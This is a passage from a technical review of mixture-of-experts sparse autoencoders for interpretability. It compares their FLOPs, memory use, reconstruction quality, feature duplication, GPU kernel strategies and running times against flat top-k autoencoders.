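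By this count, which leaves out the offset gradients, sparse kernels reduce the flat autoencoder's training FLOPs about fivefold but the mixture's only 1.7-fold. The mixture gains less because sparse kernels don't reduce the FLOPs in the router's two products, and because a third of the expert's 192 atoms are active at k = 64. Of the mixture's 1,408 units with sparse kernels, 512 are for the router, 384 for scoring the expert's atoms and 512 for the other four products. The last row is probably more realistic for a GPU, because a dense product over so few atoms should be faster than a gather.

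In the comparison at equal FLOPs, however, each expert has 24,576 atoms, so a router for eight experts adds only 0.03% to the scoring. Bistras and Johnson reused a language model's router, but a newly trained one would have added only 128 rows to the 4,096 scored for each token, or 3%.

The router's compute is therefore negligible only when N is far below √(eM), where adding experts would still reduce total compute. At the N that minimizes total compute, the router accounts for half of the scoring.

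Higher numerical precision could raise the router's share further. Fedus and colleagues found that training in bfloat16 became unstable, and fixed this by computing only the router in float32, which uses four bytes per number. Their model then trained as fast as the bfloat16 version. Each expert in their language models was far larger than the router, but in a Switch autoencoder with 128 experts, a float32 router would take up 512d bytes and the selected expert's encoder 384d. When a researcher monitors a model one token at a time, reading the router's weights would take longer than reading the encoder's. It is unclear whether routers in autoencoders need float32.

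### Memory

For each activation, a flat encoder computes M pre-activations, while a mixture computes N + eM/N scores, including the router's. With M = 24,576 atoms, N = 128 experts and e = 1, the number falls from 24,576 to 320. All the experts' weights must still be stored, because any expert may be needed for the next activation, and the router adds Nd more weights. The table gives calculated sizes for GPT-2 small, with batches of 8,192 activations and four bytes per number.

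| Stored item | Flat (megabytes) | 128 experts (megabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, gradients and Adam's running averages | 604 | 606 |
| Pre-activations and router scores | 805 | 10 |
| Total | 1,409 | 616 |

Routing reduces total memory by 56%, and the weights take up nearly all of what remains. The size of the reduction depends on the batch size. At 1,024 activations, the flat autoencoder's pre-activations take only 101 megabytes, so routing would reduce the total by about 14%. If the load is balanced, a batch also spreads over all the experts, so every expert receives gradients at nearly every step and the optimizer still has to update the whole dictionary.

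These savings require the program to run the router before it scores any atoms. A program that scores all M atoms and then masks out the unselected experts produces the same reconstruction, but does more arithmetic than a flat encoder and stores just as many pre-activations.

### Atoms that act as the router

The router's rows in a Switch autoencoder choose experts and contribute only a scale factor to the reconstruction. A hierarchical autoencoder can use the rows both to choose experts and to reconstruct the input. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) attach a small expert to each of the N atoms in an ordinary top-k autoencoder. If one of these top-level atoms represents dogs, the atoms in its expert could represent breeds. An expert runs only if its top-level atom has one of the e highest scores.

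Each expert works in a subspace of q dimensions. It projects the activation down to q numbers, scores its own atoms there, keeps the single highest, and projects the result back up to d numbers. The decoder adds this to the top-level atom's direction. With a atoms per expert, the forward pass takes approximately

2Nd + 2ed + 4eqd + 2eaq

The FLOP count has terms for the top-level encoder, the top-level decoder, the two projections and the scoring within experts. The last term is tiny because scoring an atom in the small subspace takes 2q FLOPs instead of 2d.

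Muchane and colleagues trained on activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B, for which d is 2,304, with e = 32. One of their autoencoders has 16,384 top-level atoms with 16 atoms under each, or 278,528 in all, and q = 4. By the formula, its forward pass takes about 77 million FLOPs, 1.6% more than the top level alone. A flat encoder with the same total number of atoms would take 1.28 billion. The saving is 17-fold and can never exceed 1 + a, because the encoder scores every top-level atom. A Switch router for the same number of atoms could reduce the rows to about 1,056. The hierarchical design saves much less compute than that, but its router's rows are themselves interpretable atoms.

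Muchane and colleagues report that a hierarchical autoencoder with 64 atoms under each top-level atom reconstructed about as well as a flat one that needed four times the compute. The factor of four is presumably the ratio of the top-level widths. With 8,192 top-level atoms, q = 8 and a flat dictionary of 32,768, the formula gives a compute ratio of 3.75. The hierarchical version also had twice as many active atoms, since each of the 32 selected top-level atoms adds one from its expert.

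Storage also falls, unlike in a Switch autoencoder, because the atoms in an expert share two projection matrices. The dictionary of 278,528 atoms has about 380 million weights, compared with 1.28 billion for a flat one. However, all 16 atoms in an expert must lie in the same four-dimensional subspace. Muchane and colleagues also state that the memory for a gradient step depends only on the activated parameters. This saves little in training, because each of the 32,512 activations in a batch uses 32 experts, so every expert is used about 63 times on average.

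The forward-pass formula omits one training computation. To prevent dead atoms, Muchane and colleagues penalize overlap between each top-level encoder row and the decoder directions of all other top-level atoms. Computing this penalty directly takes 2N²d FLOPs per step. For 16,384 atoms and their batch size, that is half as many as the encoder's forward pass, and the gradients take twice as many as the penalty. Computing the same value from two d × d matrices reduces the penalty, without its gradients, to about 14% of the forward pass. Muchane and colleagues do not consider the penalty crucial, and the usual auxiliary loss could replace it.

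The hierarchical version trained slightly faster than the flat baseline with the same top level. Muchane and colleagues attribute this to the baseline's auxiliary loss, which takes as much arithmetic as the hierarchy but uses memory heavily in a simple implementation. They did not optimize either program or analyze the compute in detail, so the timing shows only that the hierarchy adds little to training time.

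A hierarchy doesn't reduce the encoder's compute if it is applied after every atom has been scored. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat et al., 2026) assigns each child atom a parent and sets the child's score to zero when the parent is inactive. The formula starts from the child's score, so the encoder must score all of the roughly 24,000 atoms in the paper's GPT-2 dictionary. A program could score only the children of active parents, but this would work best with each parent's children adjacent in memory, and Tree SAE periodically moves dead children to new parents during training.

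## What routing costs in reconstruction quality

A router makes the reconstruction worse whenever the atoms it rules out would have fitted the activation better than the ones it keeps. In the main published tests, mixtures have a higher error than a flat autoencoder with the same number of atoms. When both use the same amount of arithmetic, the result depends on the width of the flat autoencoder.

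### Switch autoencoders at equal arithmetic and equal width

Mudide and colleagues trained Switch autoencoders on activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using text from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Each run took 100,000 steps of 8,192 activations, or about 820 million tokens. They measured squared error and the prediction score, which rates how well the language model predicts text from the reconstruction.

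In the FLOP-matched comparison, the mixtures had two, four or eight experts, each with 24,576 atoms, as many as the flat autoencoder. All three reconstructed better than the flat autoencoder on both measures, and accuracy improved as the number of experts grew. The mixtures also matched the flat autoencoder's final error in fewer than 20,000 steps. With eight experts and a balanced load, each expert had by then received only about 20 million activations.

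Mudide and colleagues also compared autoencoders of many sizes, and the mixture-of-experts autoencoders often needed about a tenth of the training compute to reach the same error as flat top-k autoencoders. That estimate assumes all matrix multiplications are dense, and the advantage of narrow experts would shrink if both designs used sparse kernels.

With eight experts, the mixture has 196,608 atoms. Its weights, gradients and Adam's running averages take 4.8 gigabytes of memory at four bytes per number, compared with 0.6 gigabytes for the flat autoencoder. The FLOP-matched comparison therefore tests whether using more memory can lower the error without more arithmetic. It doesn't isolate the effect of routing, because the mixture also has more atoms.

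Comparing autoencoders of the same width isolates the effect of routing on reconstruction quality. Mudide and colleagues divided 24,576 atoms among 16, 32, 64 or 128 experts, and every mixture did worse than the flat top-k autoencoder on both squared error and prediction score. The loss was small enough that some mixtures still outperformed older designs. With 16 experts, the mixture did better on both measures than a gated autoencoder of the same width, which uses a separate set of scores to decide which atoms are active. With 64 experts, it did better than a ReLU autoencoder, which limits the number of active atoms through an ℓ1 penalty instead of top-k. With 128 experts, it still did better than the ReLU autoencoder on prediction score, and on squared error at most values of k.

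Narrow experts lose some reconstruction quality because they have too few decoder directions to span the whole input space. A Switch reconstruction uses only one expert's decoder directions, so apart from the offset c, it must lie in their span. With 32 experts, each has 768 directions, just enough to span all 768 dimensions. With 128 experts, each has 192 and can span at most a quarter of the dimensions, however large k is. Selection also matters less in an expert this small, because it keeps a third of its scores at k = 64.

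The mixtures did particularly well at low k. Mudide and colleagues infer that the atoms that most reduce an activation's reconstruction error tend to belong to the same expert. At higher k, a flat autoencoder can add weaker atoms from anywhere in the dictionary, but a Switch autoencoder can add them only from the expert it has already selected.

Little is known about how much accuracy narrow experts lose on other activations and models. Mudide and colleagues also ran width-matched tests on attention, feed-forward and residual activations and on the larger Gemma 2 2B, but only with eight experts and k = 64.

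### Duplicated atoms

Several experts can learn the same atom, which is called feature duplication. Mudide and colleagues measured it by finding, for each atom, the other atom with the most similar decoder direction. For 5 to 10% of atoms, the cosine similarity between the two directions was above 0.9. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so matches this close don't arise by chance.

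In a dictionary of 24,576 atoms, 5 to 10% is about 1,200 to 2,500 atoms. That is probably too few to explain most of the loss at equal width, because removing them all would still leave at least 22,000 atoms. The restricted choice of atoms is a more likely main cause. However, the 0.9 threshold is strict and misses cases where two experts divide the same concept into atoms differently.

A program can't simply delete the copies after training, because an expert that runs alone can't use the other experts' atoms. But it can list the copies by comparing all pairs of decoder directions, which takes 0.93 trillion FLOPs for this dictionary, or about a millisecond at an H100's peak rate. A researcher could then give all the copies the same label.

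Without such a list, duplication can hide similarities between tokens. Xu and colleagues compared the active atoms for pairs of tokens drawn from 13,500 verb tokens. With one active expert, most pairs shared no atoms. They attribute this to redundancy, since tokens with similar meanings often activated different copies of the same concept. In a separate test on 1,500 past-tense verbs, the single-expert autoencoder spread the verbs widely across its experts, while autoencoders with several active experts concentrated them in a few.

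The experts in a Switch autoencoder also don't correspond to obvious topics. Muchane and colleagues, whose hierarchical design deliberately groups related atoms, note that Switch decoder directions don't cluster in any particular way. The interpretability of individual atoms seems unaffected. Mudide and colleagues found Switch atoms about as interpretable as those of other designs in automated tests, where a language model explains what an atom responds to and the explanation is then scored.

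### Several active experts

A mixture with several active experts, such as Scale SAE, can combine atoms that a Switch router would keep apart. Xu and colleagues trained Scale SAE on the same layer of GPT-2 small as Mudide and colleagues, also for 100,000 steps on OpenWebText. Their Scale and Switch autoencoders both scored 768 of 24,576 atoms per activation. The last column below gives the calculated number of sets of 768 atoms each router can select.

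| Design | Active experts | Router rows | Possible sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat top-k, 768 atoms | none | 0 | 1 |
| Switch | 1 of 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Scale SAE | 2 of 64 | 64 | 2,016 |
| Scale SAE | 4 of 128 | 128 | 10.7 million |
| Scale SAE | 8 of 256 | 256 | 410 trillion |

On OpenWebText, Scale SAE had a lower error than every baseline at every k. Its error was 37% lower than the next-best design's at k = 32, 42% lower at k = 64 and 43% lower at k = 128. Xu and colleagues' headline figure, a 24% lower error than earlier mixture-of-experts autoencoders, is presumably an average that includes small values of k, where the advantage was smaller.

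Xu and colleagues also compared the designs' prediction scores on biomedical exam questions, where the lower error brought a smaller benefit. Scale SAE scored slightly below the flat autoencoder when k was four or less and above it when k was eight or more, but Xu and colleagues describe the two as comparable overall. Scale SAE scored higher than all the baselines in automated interpretability tests judged by the language model Llama 3. A dictionary with only 768 atoms probably has to combine unrelated concepts in one atom, so the flat autoencoder was not a demanding baseline in this test.

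Xu and colleagues also report a 99% reduction in redundancy, which they define as the share of atoms with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to at least one other atom. The same reduction in the 5 to 10% redundancy that Mudide and colleagues found would leave 12 to 25 of 24,576 atoms with a near-copy. Most of the remaining similarity in Scale SAE was between atoms of the same expert, so copies in different experts had become rare.

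Activating a second expert brought most of the improvement in error and training stability. Error was high and training was unstable with one active expert, and results were similar with two or more. The gain from one expert to two may partly reflect extra arithmetic. A related test in the appendix used 64 experts throughout, and if this one did too, two active experts scored twice as many atoms as one. Sixteen would have scored 6,144 atoms, a quarter of the dictionary, yet did worse than two at some values of k.

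The probability factor may explain why more experts didn't help. The selected experts' probabilities sum to at most 1, so with sixteen active experts the average factor is at most 1/16. The experts can learn larger weights to compensate for a constant factor, but the probabilities vary between activations and distort the atoms' strengths. Xu and colleagues did not test a version without the factor.

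Feature scaling, which stretches each expert's encoder rows away from their average, reduced reconstruction error in nearly all settings. With 16 active experts, it cut the error by 10.9% on average and almost removed the poor results at some values of k. An ordinary encoder can represent the same weights, so the benefit must come from how scaling changes training.

Feature scaling also cut the share of near-copies by more than half at k = 16. The stretching itself could explain part of that reduction. For example, the rows (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) have a cosine of 0.92. Doubling their distance from the average row, (1, 0), gives (1, 0.4) and (1, −0.4), which have a cosine of 0.72. The pair would no longer count as near-copies, though both rows still respond to the same main direction. This explanation applies only if Xu and colleagues compared encoder rows, and they don't specify whether they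 used those or decoder directions.

Xu and colleagues show how experts share an activation, using the word "apples" in a sentence about fruit. The router selected eight experts, and the eight strongest atoms came from four of them. One expert supplied atoms for plural nouns, plants, countable nouns and fruits. Another supplied two atoms for the company Apple, so some duplication remained within that expert. Xu and colleagues found no clear meaning for one of the eight atoms, and they describe expert specialization as imperfect.

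### Why the two Switch results differ

Mudide and colleagues found that Switch SAEs did better than flat top-k SAEs at equal FLOPs, while Xu and colleagues found that they did no better. The two comparisons differ mainly in the width of the flat baseline.

| Comparison | Flat atoms | Mixture atoms | Rows the mixture scores | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mudide and colleagues, FLOP-matched | 24,576 | 49,152 to 196,608 | 24,578 to 24,584 | Switch |
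| Mudide and colleagues, width-matched | 24,576 | 24,576 | 320 to 1,552 | flat |
| Xu and colleagues, Switch | 768 | 24,576 | 800 | neither clearly |
| Xu and colleagues, Scale SAE | 768 | 24,576 | 832 to 1,024 | Scale SAE |

In Mudide and colleagues' FLOP-matched mixtures, each expert has 24,576 atoms, 32 times the activation dimension d, so an activation sent to the wrong expert still has many atoms to draw on. In Xu and colleagues' Switch baseline, each expert has 768 atoms, the same as d, so a routing mistake leaves far fewer alternatives. Each expert in that baseline also receives a thirty-second of the activations, compared with at least an eighth in the FLOP-matched mixtures.

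Both papers include a Switch autoencoder with 32 experts of 768 atoms each. Mudide and colleagues found it worse than a flat dictionary of 24,576 atoms, and Xu and colleagues found it no better than a flat dictionary of 768 atoms. These results can both be true, because neither group made the other's comparison.

Differences in training may still have contributed. In Mudide and colleagues' tests, the 32-expert autoencoder had better prediction scores than a gated autoencoder with 24,576 atoms. A flat dictionary of 768 atoms seems unlikely to match it. The instability that Xu and colleagues saw with a single active expert also suggests that their Switch autoencoders trained less well.

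Xu and colleagues attribute the weak Switch results to duplication, but duplication alone can explain only a tie with the flat autoencoder. If all 32 experts learned the flat autoencoder's exact dictionary and the router gave its chosen expert a probability near 1, Switch would nearly match its error. On the biomedical text, Switch did worse than flat top-k at k of 32 or more. The experts must therefore have been worse than copies of the flat dictionary, perhaps because each was trained on less data or because the router was less reliable on unfamiliar text.

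The flat baseline would need 832 to 1,024 atoms to match the amount of scoring Scale SAE does with its router included. A third more atoms would probably not close an error gap of around 40%, but they could change the ranking in prediction scores, where the designs were close.

Most researchers also wouldn't consider a flat autoencoder with 768 atoms a realistic alternative, because they train sparse autoencoders to find more concepts than an activation has dimensions. A researcher who wants 24,576 atoms would compare Scale SAE with a flat dictionary of that width, but Xu and colleagues did not run that comparison. Their results therefore don't measure how much accuracy Scale SAE loses through routing. Comparing Scale SAE with Switch is more informative, because both have the same total number of atoms and score 768 of them. That comparison supports dividing the scored atoms among several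 smaller experts, although the Scale SAE figures also include the benefit of feature scaling.

### How much depends on the router

Bistras and Johnson measured the effect of making the assignment to experts arbitrary. Their autoencoder has one dictionary for each of the 128 experts in Gemma 4 26B-A4B and reconstructs those experts' individual outputs. They compared it with three controls over ten million tokens. Every version selected up to 32 atoms per token, four for each of the eight experts the language model had activated.

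| How the dictionary is chosen | Total atoms | Atoms scored per token | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language model's own expert | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.518 |
| Router rank, wide dictionaries | 65,536 | 65,536 | 0.481 |
| Router rank, narrow dictionaries | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.458 |
| Expert numbers shuffled for each sequence | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.387 |

The rank controls have only eight dictionaries. One handles the output of whichever expert the router scored highest, another the second highest, and so on. The shuffled control keeps all 128 dictionaries but changes which expert each one handles from one text sequence to the next.

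Shuffling, which divided the outputs arbitrarily among the dictionaries, gave a worse reconstruction than the narrow rank control, even though the shuffled version had 16 times as many atoms in total and scored the same number per token. Each shuffled dictionary had to represent the outputs of all the experts, but was trained on about 625,000 outputs instead of ten million. A Switch router that separates activations poorly could have the same problem, which would explain how it can reconstruct activations less accurately than a flat autoencoder as wide as one expert.

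More data might reduce this loss. The shuffled version was 0.145 behind the narrow rank control after two million tokens and 0.071 behind after ten million. Both values come from a single training run per seed, with a learning rate that changed throughout, so they don't show where the gap would settle.

Routing with the correct expert numbers improved the reconstruction. The routed autoencoder explained 0.518 of the variance, compared with 0.481 for the wide rank control, which scored 16 times as many atoms. The routed autoencoder also better predicted each expert's output from the language model layer's input (0.432, compared with 0.347 for the wide rank control and 0.371 for the narrow one).

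This advantage may not carry over to ordinary activations. Each expert's output lies in a subspace with at most 704 dimensions, out of the model's 2,816, so knowing which expert ran narrows down the possible outputs. GPT-2 small's residual activations have no such built-in division, so a Switch router must find one. The training run was also short, at ten million tokens, and Bistras and Johnson note that the wide control might improve with longer training or its own tuning. They did not test a learned router on the same dictionaries or count duplicated atoms.

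### Shared experts

One proposed remedy for duplication is a shared expert, which runs for every activation and holds the concepts that all the other experts would otherwise learn separately. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a survey of language models, traces the method to DeepSeekMoE, which has a fixed number of shared experts and a router that selects among the rest for each token.

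In an autoencoder, a shared expert with S atoms would change the number of rows scored per activation to

N + S + e(M − S)/N

A shared expert is worthwhile mainly for concepts that nearly every expert has learned. For example, a mixture that splits 24,576 atoms among 64 experts and activates one of them scores 448 rows per activation. If 5 to 10% of its atoms were duplicates and every duplicated concept had a copy in all 64 experts, there would be only 19 to 38 such concepts, and a shared expert holding them all would add at most about 8% to the scoring. If each duplicated concept had just two copies, there would be about 610 to 1,230 of them, and scoring them for every activation would multiply the total by 2.4 to 3.7.

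A router with two or more active experts could learn to select the same general expert every time, but the load-balancing loss penalizes this. With two of 64 experts active and a uniform load, the loss is 2. If one expert ran for every activation with a router probability of 0.5, and the rest shared the remaining load equally, the loss would rise to about 32. A separate shared expert avoids the penalty because the router doesn't select it. Its output also doesn't need to be multiplied by a router probability, so common concepts would keep their full strength.

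No one seems to have published a test of a separate shared expert in a sparse autoencoder. The closest tested design is the hierarchical autoencoder of Muchane and colleagues, which always scores its top-level atoms and runs small experts only under the active ones. It represents a corgi as the sum of a direction for dogs and a direction for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs, so the experts don't each need an atom for the general concept. During training, an extra term weighted 0.1 penalizes the error of the top level alone, which encourages the general atoms to be useful without the experts.

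Muchane and colleagues trained the hierarchical autoencoder on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in several languages. With either 16 or 64 atoms in each expert, it explained more variance than flat top-k across the widths they tried, and the language model predicted text better when given its reconstructions. But the hierarchical version had twice as many active atoms, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of shared general atoms from that of using more atoms.

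## From counted operations to running time

The code released with the Switch autoencoder apparently did not skip the unselected experts, although the calculated savings depend on skipping them. A commenter on Mudide's online announcement, who had looked at the code, said it seemed to run the whole encoder on every activation and then mask the atoms of the unselected experts. With 24,576 atoms and 128 experts, this means scoring 24,704 rows per activation, including the router's, instead of 320. If the commenter read the code correctly, the published FLOP curves were for an implementation that had not yet been written. The reconstruction results should still hold, as the commenter also said.

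The commenter asked whether the design trained faster in practice. Mudide replied that flat autoencoders took substantially longer to train as they got wider, even when they all fitted on one GPU. He inferred that the encoder's forward pass was a major bottleneck. He was also working on expert parallelism, which places experts on different GPUs, and hoped it would speed up training considerably. He gave no running time for a Switch autoencoder. His observation doesn't show that the encoder's arithmetic caused the slowdown, because the memory traffic for pre-activations and optimizer updates also grows with width.

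Later work does not establish whether fewer counted operations shorten running time. Xu and colleagues compare designs matched by FLOPs, but their reconstruction errors would be the same whether or not their program skips unselected experts.

Developers of mixture-of-experts language models have measured the gap between FLOPs and time more directly. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, express it as a product of two ratios:

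H_MoE / H_dense = (F_MoE / F_dense) × (R_dense / R_MoE)

The GPU-hours needed to reach a given quality are H = F/R, where F is the number of useful FLOPs required and R is the number of useful FLOPs the program completes per GPU-hour. A mixture lowers F, but it can also lower R. In early tests, throughput fell as the number of experts grew, even though each token used nearly the same amount of arithmetic. In *EntropyMoE* (2026), which adds experts to a language model that reads raw bytes, the mixtures took about twice as long per training step as the dense baseline.

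### Sorting activations by expert

A GPU multiplies efficiently when many activations share the same weights, so a program first has to group the activations by expert. *MegaBlocks* (Gale, Narayanan and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure for language models. Suppose a router sends five activations to experts 2, 1, 3, 1 and 2.

1. Count the activations for each expert. Experts 1 and 2 have two each, and expert 3 has one.
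2. Copy the activations into a new array ordered by expert, which gives the order 2, 4, 1, 5, 3.
3. Multiply the first two rows by expert 1's weights, the next two by expert 2's, and the last by expert 3's.
4. Copy the results back into the original order and multiply each by its router probability.

With several active experts, step 2 makes e copies of each activation, and step 4 adds up their outputs.

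The copying involves no FLOPs but takes time. For 8,192 activations from GPT-2 small at two bytes per number, each copy reads and writes 25 megabytes in total, which takes 7.5 microseconds at an H100's peak bandwidth. Scoring the selected atoms takes only 2.4 microseconds at the H100's peak arithmetic rate. A kernel can avoid the first copy by fetching the activations in sorted order as it multiplies.

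### Loops, padded batches and blocks

The multiplication in step 3 is awkward because the experts have different numbers of activations. One way to avoid sorting is to give every activation its own copy of its expert's weights and multiply all the pairs in one batch. With 128 experts of 192 atoms, the encoder copies for 8,192 activations would take 2.4 gigabytes, compared with 38 megabytes for the whole encoder. A developer who considered this method in the same online discussion found that a simple loop over the experts was much faster for large dictionaries and batches, and also faster than an ordinary dense product.

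A loop works best with a few wide experts. A flat encoder with 24,576 atoms takes about 313 microseconds for this batch at peak rates, so a loop over 128 experts is faster only if each pass takes less than 2.4 microseconds, but launching a GPU routine usually takes a few microseconds. In the FLOP-matched Switch autoencoder, each of the eight experts has 24,576 atoms and its matrix product takes about 39 microseconds, so the launch delay matters little.

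The loop can also make the GPU wait for the CPU, which needs the number of activations for each expert before it can launch the products. Tao and colleagues removed this delay from their language-model training by keeping the counts on the GPU and scheduling the products there.

A padded batch replaces the loop with one batched multiplication, in which every expert must have the same number of rows. The program fixes that number in advance:

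capacity = (T / N) × capacity factor

With T = 8,192, N = 128 and a capacity factor of 1.5, each expert has room for 96 activations. If an expert receives 20, the program fills the other 76 rows with zeros. If it receives 120, the program drops 24, and no expert processes them.

Dropping is more harmful in an autoencoder than in a language model, whose residual connection carries a dropped token's representation past the layer. An autoencoder reconstructs a dropped activation as just the offset c. Even if a router assigned activations at random with equal probability, the number per expert would vary by about 8 around the average of 64, and a capacity factor of 1 would drop about 5% of activations. If the autoencoder otherwise left 10% of the variance unexplained, dropping would raise that to about 14.5%.

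Gale and colleagues measured the effect of dropping tokens in language models with 64 experts. Compared with a dense model, a mixture with a capacity factor of 1 lowered the validation loss by 0.15, and one that dropped no tokens lowered it by 0.26. Padding to avoid drops more than doubled the arithmetic in the expert layers. They also cite earlier work in which some models needed a capacity factor of 11 to avoid drops.

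MegaBlocks neither drops activations nor requires every expert to have the same capacity. It treats the experts' products as one large matrix that is zero except for a rectangle for each expert, and divides each rectangle into blocks of 128 by 128. Its kernels compute only these blocks, and an expert with more activations has more of them. On evenly loaded experts, the kernels averaged 98.6% of the throughput of NVIDIA's batched multiplication.

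On eight A100 GPUs, MegaBlocks trained three sizes of language model 1.38, 2.0 and 4.35 times as fast as a system that padded enough to avoid dropping tokens. Part of the gain came from memory, since padding forced the other system to use smaller batches. MegaBlocks reached the same loss 1.18 to 1.38 times as fast as systems that dropped tokens, with the best capacity factor for each.

These results may not transfer to narrow autoencoders. Gale and colleagues designed the blocks for experts that each receive thousands of tokens, and their kernels round each expert's rows up to a multiple of 128. A Switch expert that receives 64 activations would fill half a block along the rows, and its 192 atoms would fill one and a half blocks along the columns. The table gives calculated values for one batch of 8,192 activations routed uniformly at random among 128 experts.

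| Method | Separate products | Atom scores computed (millions) | Activations dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score all atoms, then mask | 1 | 201 | none |
| Loop over experts | 128 | 1.6 | none |
| Padded batch, capacity factor 1 | 1 | 1.6 | about 5% |
| Padded batch, capacity factor 1.5 | 1 | 2.4 | almost none |
| Blocks of 128 by 128 | 1 | 4.2 | none |

Using blocks takes more than twice as much arithmetic as the loop, but still requires only about 2% of the scores that masking does. Smaller blocks would reduce the waste, and Gale and colleagues suggest them for small batches.

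Other grouped kernels have a similar limitation. They multiply each expert's rows by that expert's weights in a single launch, without a common capacity, but they still use fixed-size tiles. *MonoMoE* (2026), which presents a kernel for running language models on small batches, describes experts whose only tile is mostly empty. Tao and colleagues also use grouped multiplication, but found that it was not always faster than padding.

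### When experts are memory-bound

A batch of 8,192 activations divided evenly among 128 experts gives each expert 64. Scoring them takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions for each encoder weight, and each 16-bit weight occupies two bytes. The arithmetic intensity is therefore 64 FLOPs per byte of weights, far below the H100's balance of about 295 FLOPs per byte. If we count only the memory traffic from reading weights, the batch would need about 37,800 activations, or 295 per expert, to be compute-bound.

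No batch is large enough once the activations and scores are included. With T/N activations and M/N atoms per expert, the intensity formula for a flat encoder becomes

(T/N)(M/N)d / ((T/N)d + (M/N)d + (T/N)(M/N))

For 64 activations and 192 atoms, the intensity is 45 FLOPs per byte. As the batch grows, reading weights becomes a negligible share of the memory traffic, but the kernel still has to read d numbers for each activation and uses them to score only 192 atoms, so the intensity can't rise above 154. Even if the kernel kept the scores on the chip instead of writing them out, the limit would be 192.

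The table gives calculated values for GPT-2 small on an H100, with 16-bit numbers and balanced loads. The last row is the FLOP-matched Switch autoencoder.

| Experts | Atoms per expert | FLOPs per byte at T = 8,192 | Upper limit | Batch needed to be compute-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 192 | 45 | 154 | none is enough |
| 64 | 384 | 85 | 256 | none is enough |
| 32 | 768 | 154 | 384 | 40,700 |
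| 16 | 1,536 | 256 | 512 | 11,100 |
| 8 | 24,576 | 431 | 745 | 3,900 |

*SonicMoE* (2025) finds the same pattern in language models, where arithmetic intensity falls as experts get smaller or as each token uses a smaller share of them. Newer chips can also have a higher balance. *LatentMoE* (2026) gives 1,250 FLOPs per byte for NVIDIA's GB200, though probably for arithmetic on numbers smaller than 16 bits.

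A memory-bound mixture can still be much faster than a compute-bound flat encoder. At peak rates, the router takes about 4 microseconds for this batch, sorting takes 8 and the experts take 16. The total is 28 microseconds, about 11 times faster than the flat encoder's 313. The speedup is smaller than the 77-fold reduction in arithmetic because the mixture runs at only 15% of the chip's peak arithmetic rate. In Tao and colleagues' terms, F falls 77-fold and R falls about sevenfold.

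Including one pass over the atom scores for top-k selection raises the mixture's estimated speedup to about 15-fold, because a flat encoder has 128 times as many scores to read. These estimates leave out launch delays, which could easily exceed 28 microseconds if the program runs many small routines.

Uneven routing makes the least-used experts even less efficient, because the program reads their weights for only a few activations. *Sieve* (2026), a hardware design for running mixtures, measured this in language models. With a batch size of 256, just over half of the experts in two recent models were still memory-bound. Mixtral, an older model with only eight experts per layer, had almost no memory-bound experts once the batch size reached 64.

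When a researcher monitors a model one token at a time, reading 320 rows instead of 24,576 cuts the encoder's reading time from about 11 microseconds to 0.15. But the program must finish routing before it can fetch the expert's weights. If each step needs its own kernel launch and a launch takes 3 microseconds, the mixture takes about 6 microseconds and the flat encoder about 14, so the mixture is only about 2.3 times as fast. Fusing the steps into one kernel, as *MonoMoE* does for language models, would recover some of the lost speedup.

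The reduction in memory traffic also shrinks as the batch grows. If a researcher monitors 64 conversations at once and routing is random and even, the activations use about 51 of the 128 experts at each step. With 256 conversations, they use about 111, so the program reads most of the dictionary.

### The optimizer's share of a training step

Tao and colleagues use the term "capacity tax" for costs that grow with a mixture's total parameters rather than with the parameters each token uses. In a Switch autoencoder, the clearest example is Adam's update. For 24,576 atoms, the update takes about 0.32 milliseconds at an H100's peak bandwidth, with or without a router.

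With sparse kernels and k = 64, the flat autoencoder's work outside the optimizer update takes about 1.3 milliseconds for a batch of 8,192, not counting top-k selection. Even if routing eliminated that work, a whole training step would be only about five times as fast, although the FLOP count falls 35-fold. A larger batch spreads the update over more activations. With the 131,072 activations that Gao and colleagues usually used, the maximum speedup would be about 66-fold, so the optimizer would no longer be the main limit on speed gains from routing.

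### Experts on several GPUs

A dictionary too large for one GPU has to be split across several. In expert parallelism, each GPU holds some of the experts, and the program sends each activation to the GPU that holds its expert. This exchange is called all-to-all because every GPU may have activations to send to every other GPU. Tao and colleagues adopted expert parallelism to replace a method in which the GPUs repeatedly gathered the weights, which made traffic grow with the total number of parameters.

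With 128 experts spread across eight GPUs and 1,024 activations starting on each GPU, even routing sends seven eighths of the activations to a different GPU. Each GPU therefore sends 896 activations, or 1.4 megabytes at two bytes per number. This takes about 3 microseconds at the H100's peak NVLink speed of 450 gigabytes per second in each direction, longer than the roughly 2 microseconds each GPU spends scoring activations. A flat dictionary divided among the same GPUs requires eight times as much traffic, because every GPU needs every activation.

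In a language model, the experts' outputs have to return to the GPUs where the tokens started. A Switch autoencoder could avoid most of that return traffic during training. With one active expert, the GPU that holds the expert has both the original activation and the complete reconstruction, so it can calculate the error and the expert's gradients. The only gradient it has to send back is one number for the router's probability. With two or more active experts on different GPUs, the program has to combine their outputs before it can calculate the error.

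Uneven loads slow all the GPUs, because none can begin the next step until the busiest one finishes. If a quarter of the batch went to one GPU's experts instead of an eighth, that GPU would receive twice as much data. Its scoring would take only about 30% longer, since most of the scoring time goes to reading the weights of its 16 experts.

The load-balancing loss does not guarantee even loads. Tao and colleagues describe a failure they call Token Gerrymandering, in which a router learns to lower the loss while the imbalance grows. They demonstrate it with an analytic example and one training run. Researchers training a mixture should therefore also track how many activations each expert receives.

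Tao and colleagues found that running communication and computation at the same time to hide the communication delay can add more time to the computation than it saves.

### Measured times for autoencoders

No one seems to have published a comparison of running times between a Switch or Scale autoencoder and a flat one. The closest measurement is from Bistras and Johnson, whose routed autoencoder trained more slowly than a control, even though the control scored more atoms. The routed version had 128 small dictionaries and the control had eight large ones, so smaller matrix products and more kernel launches could explain the slowdown.

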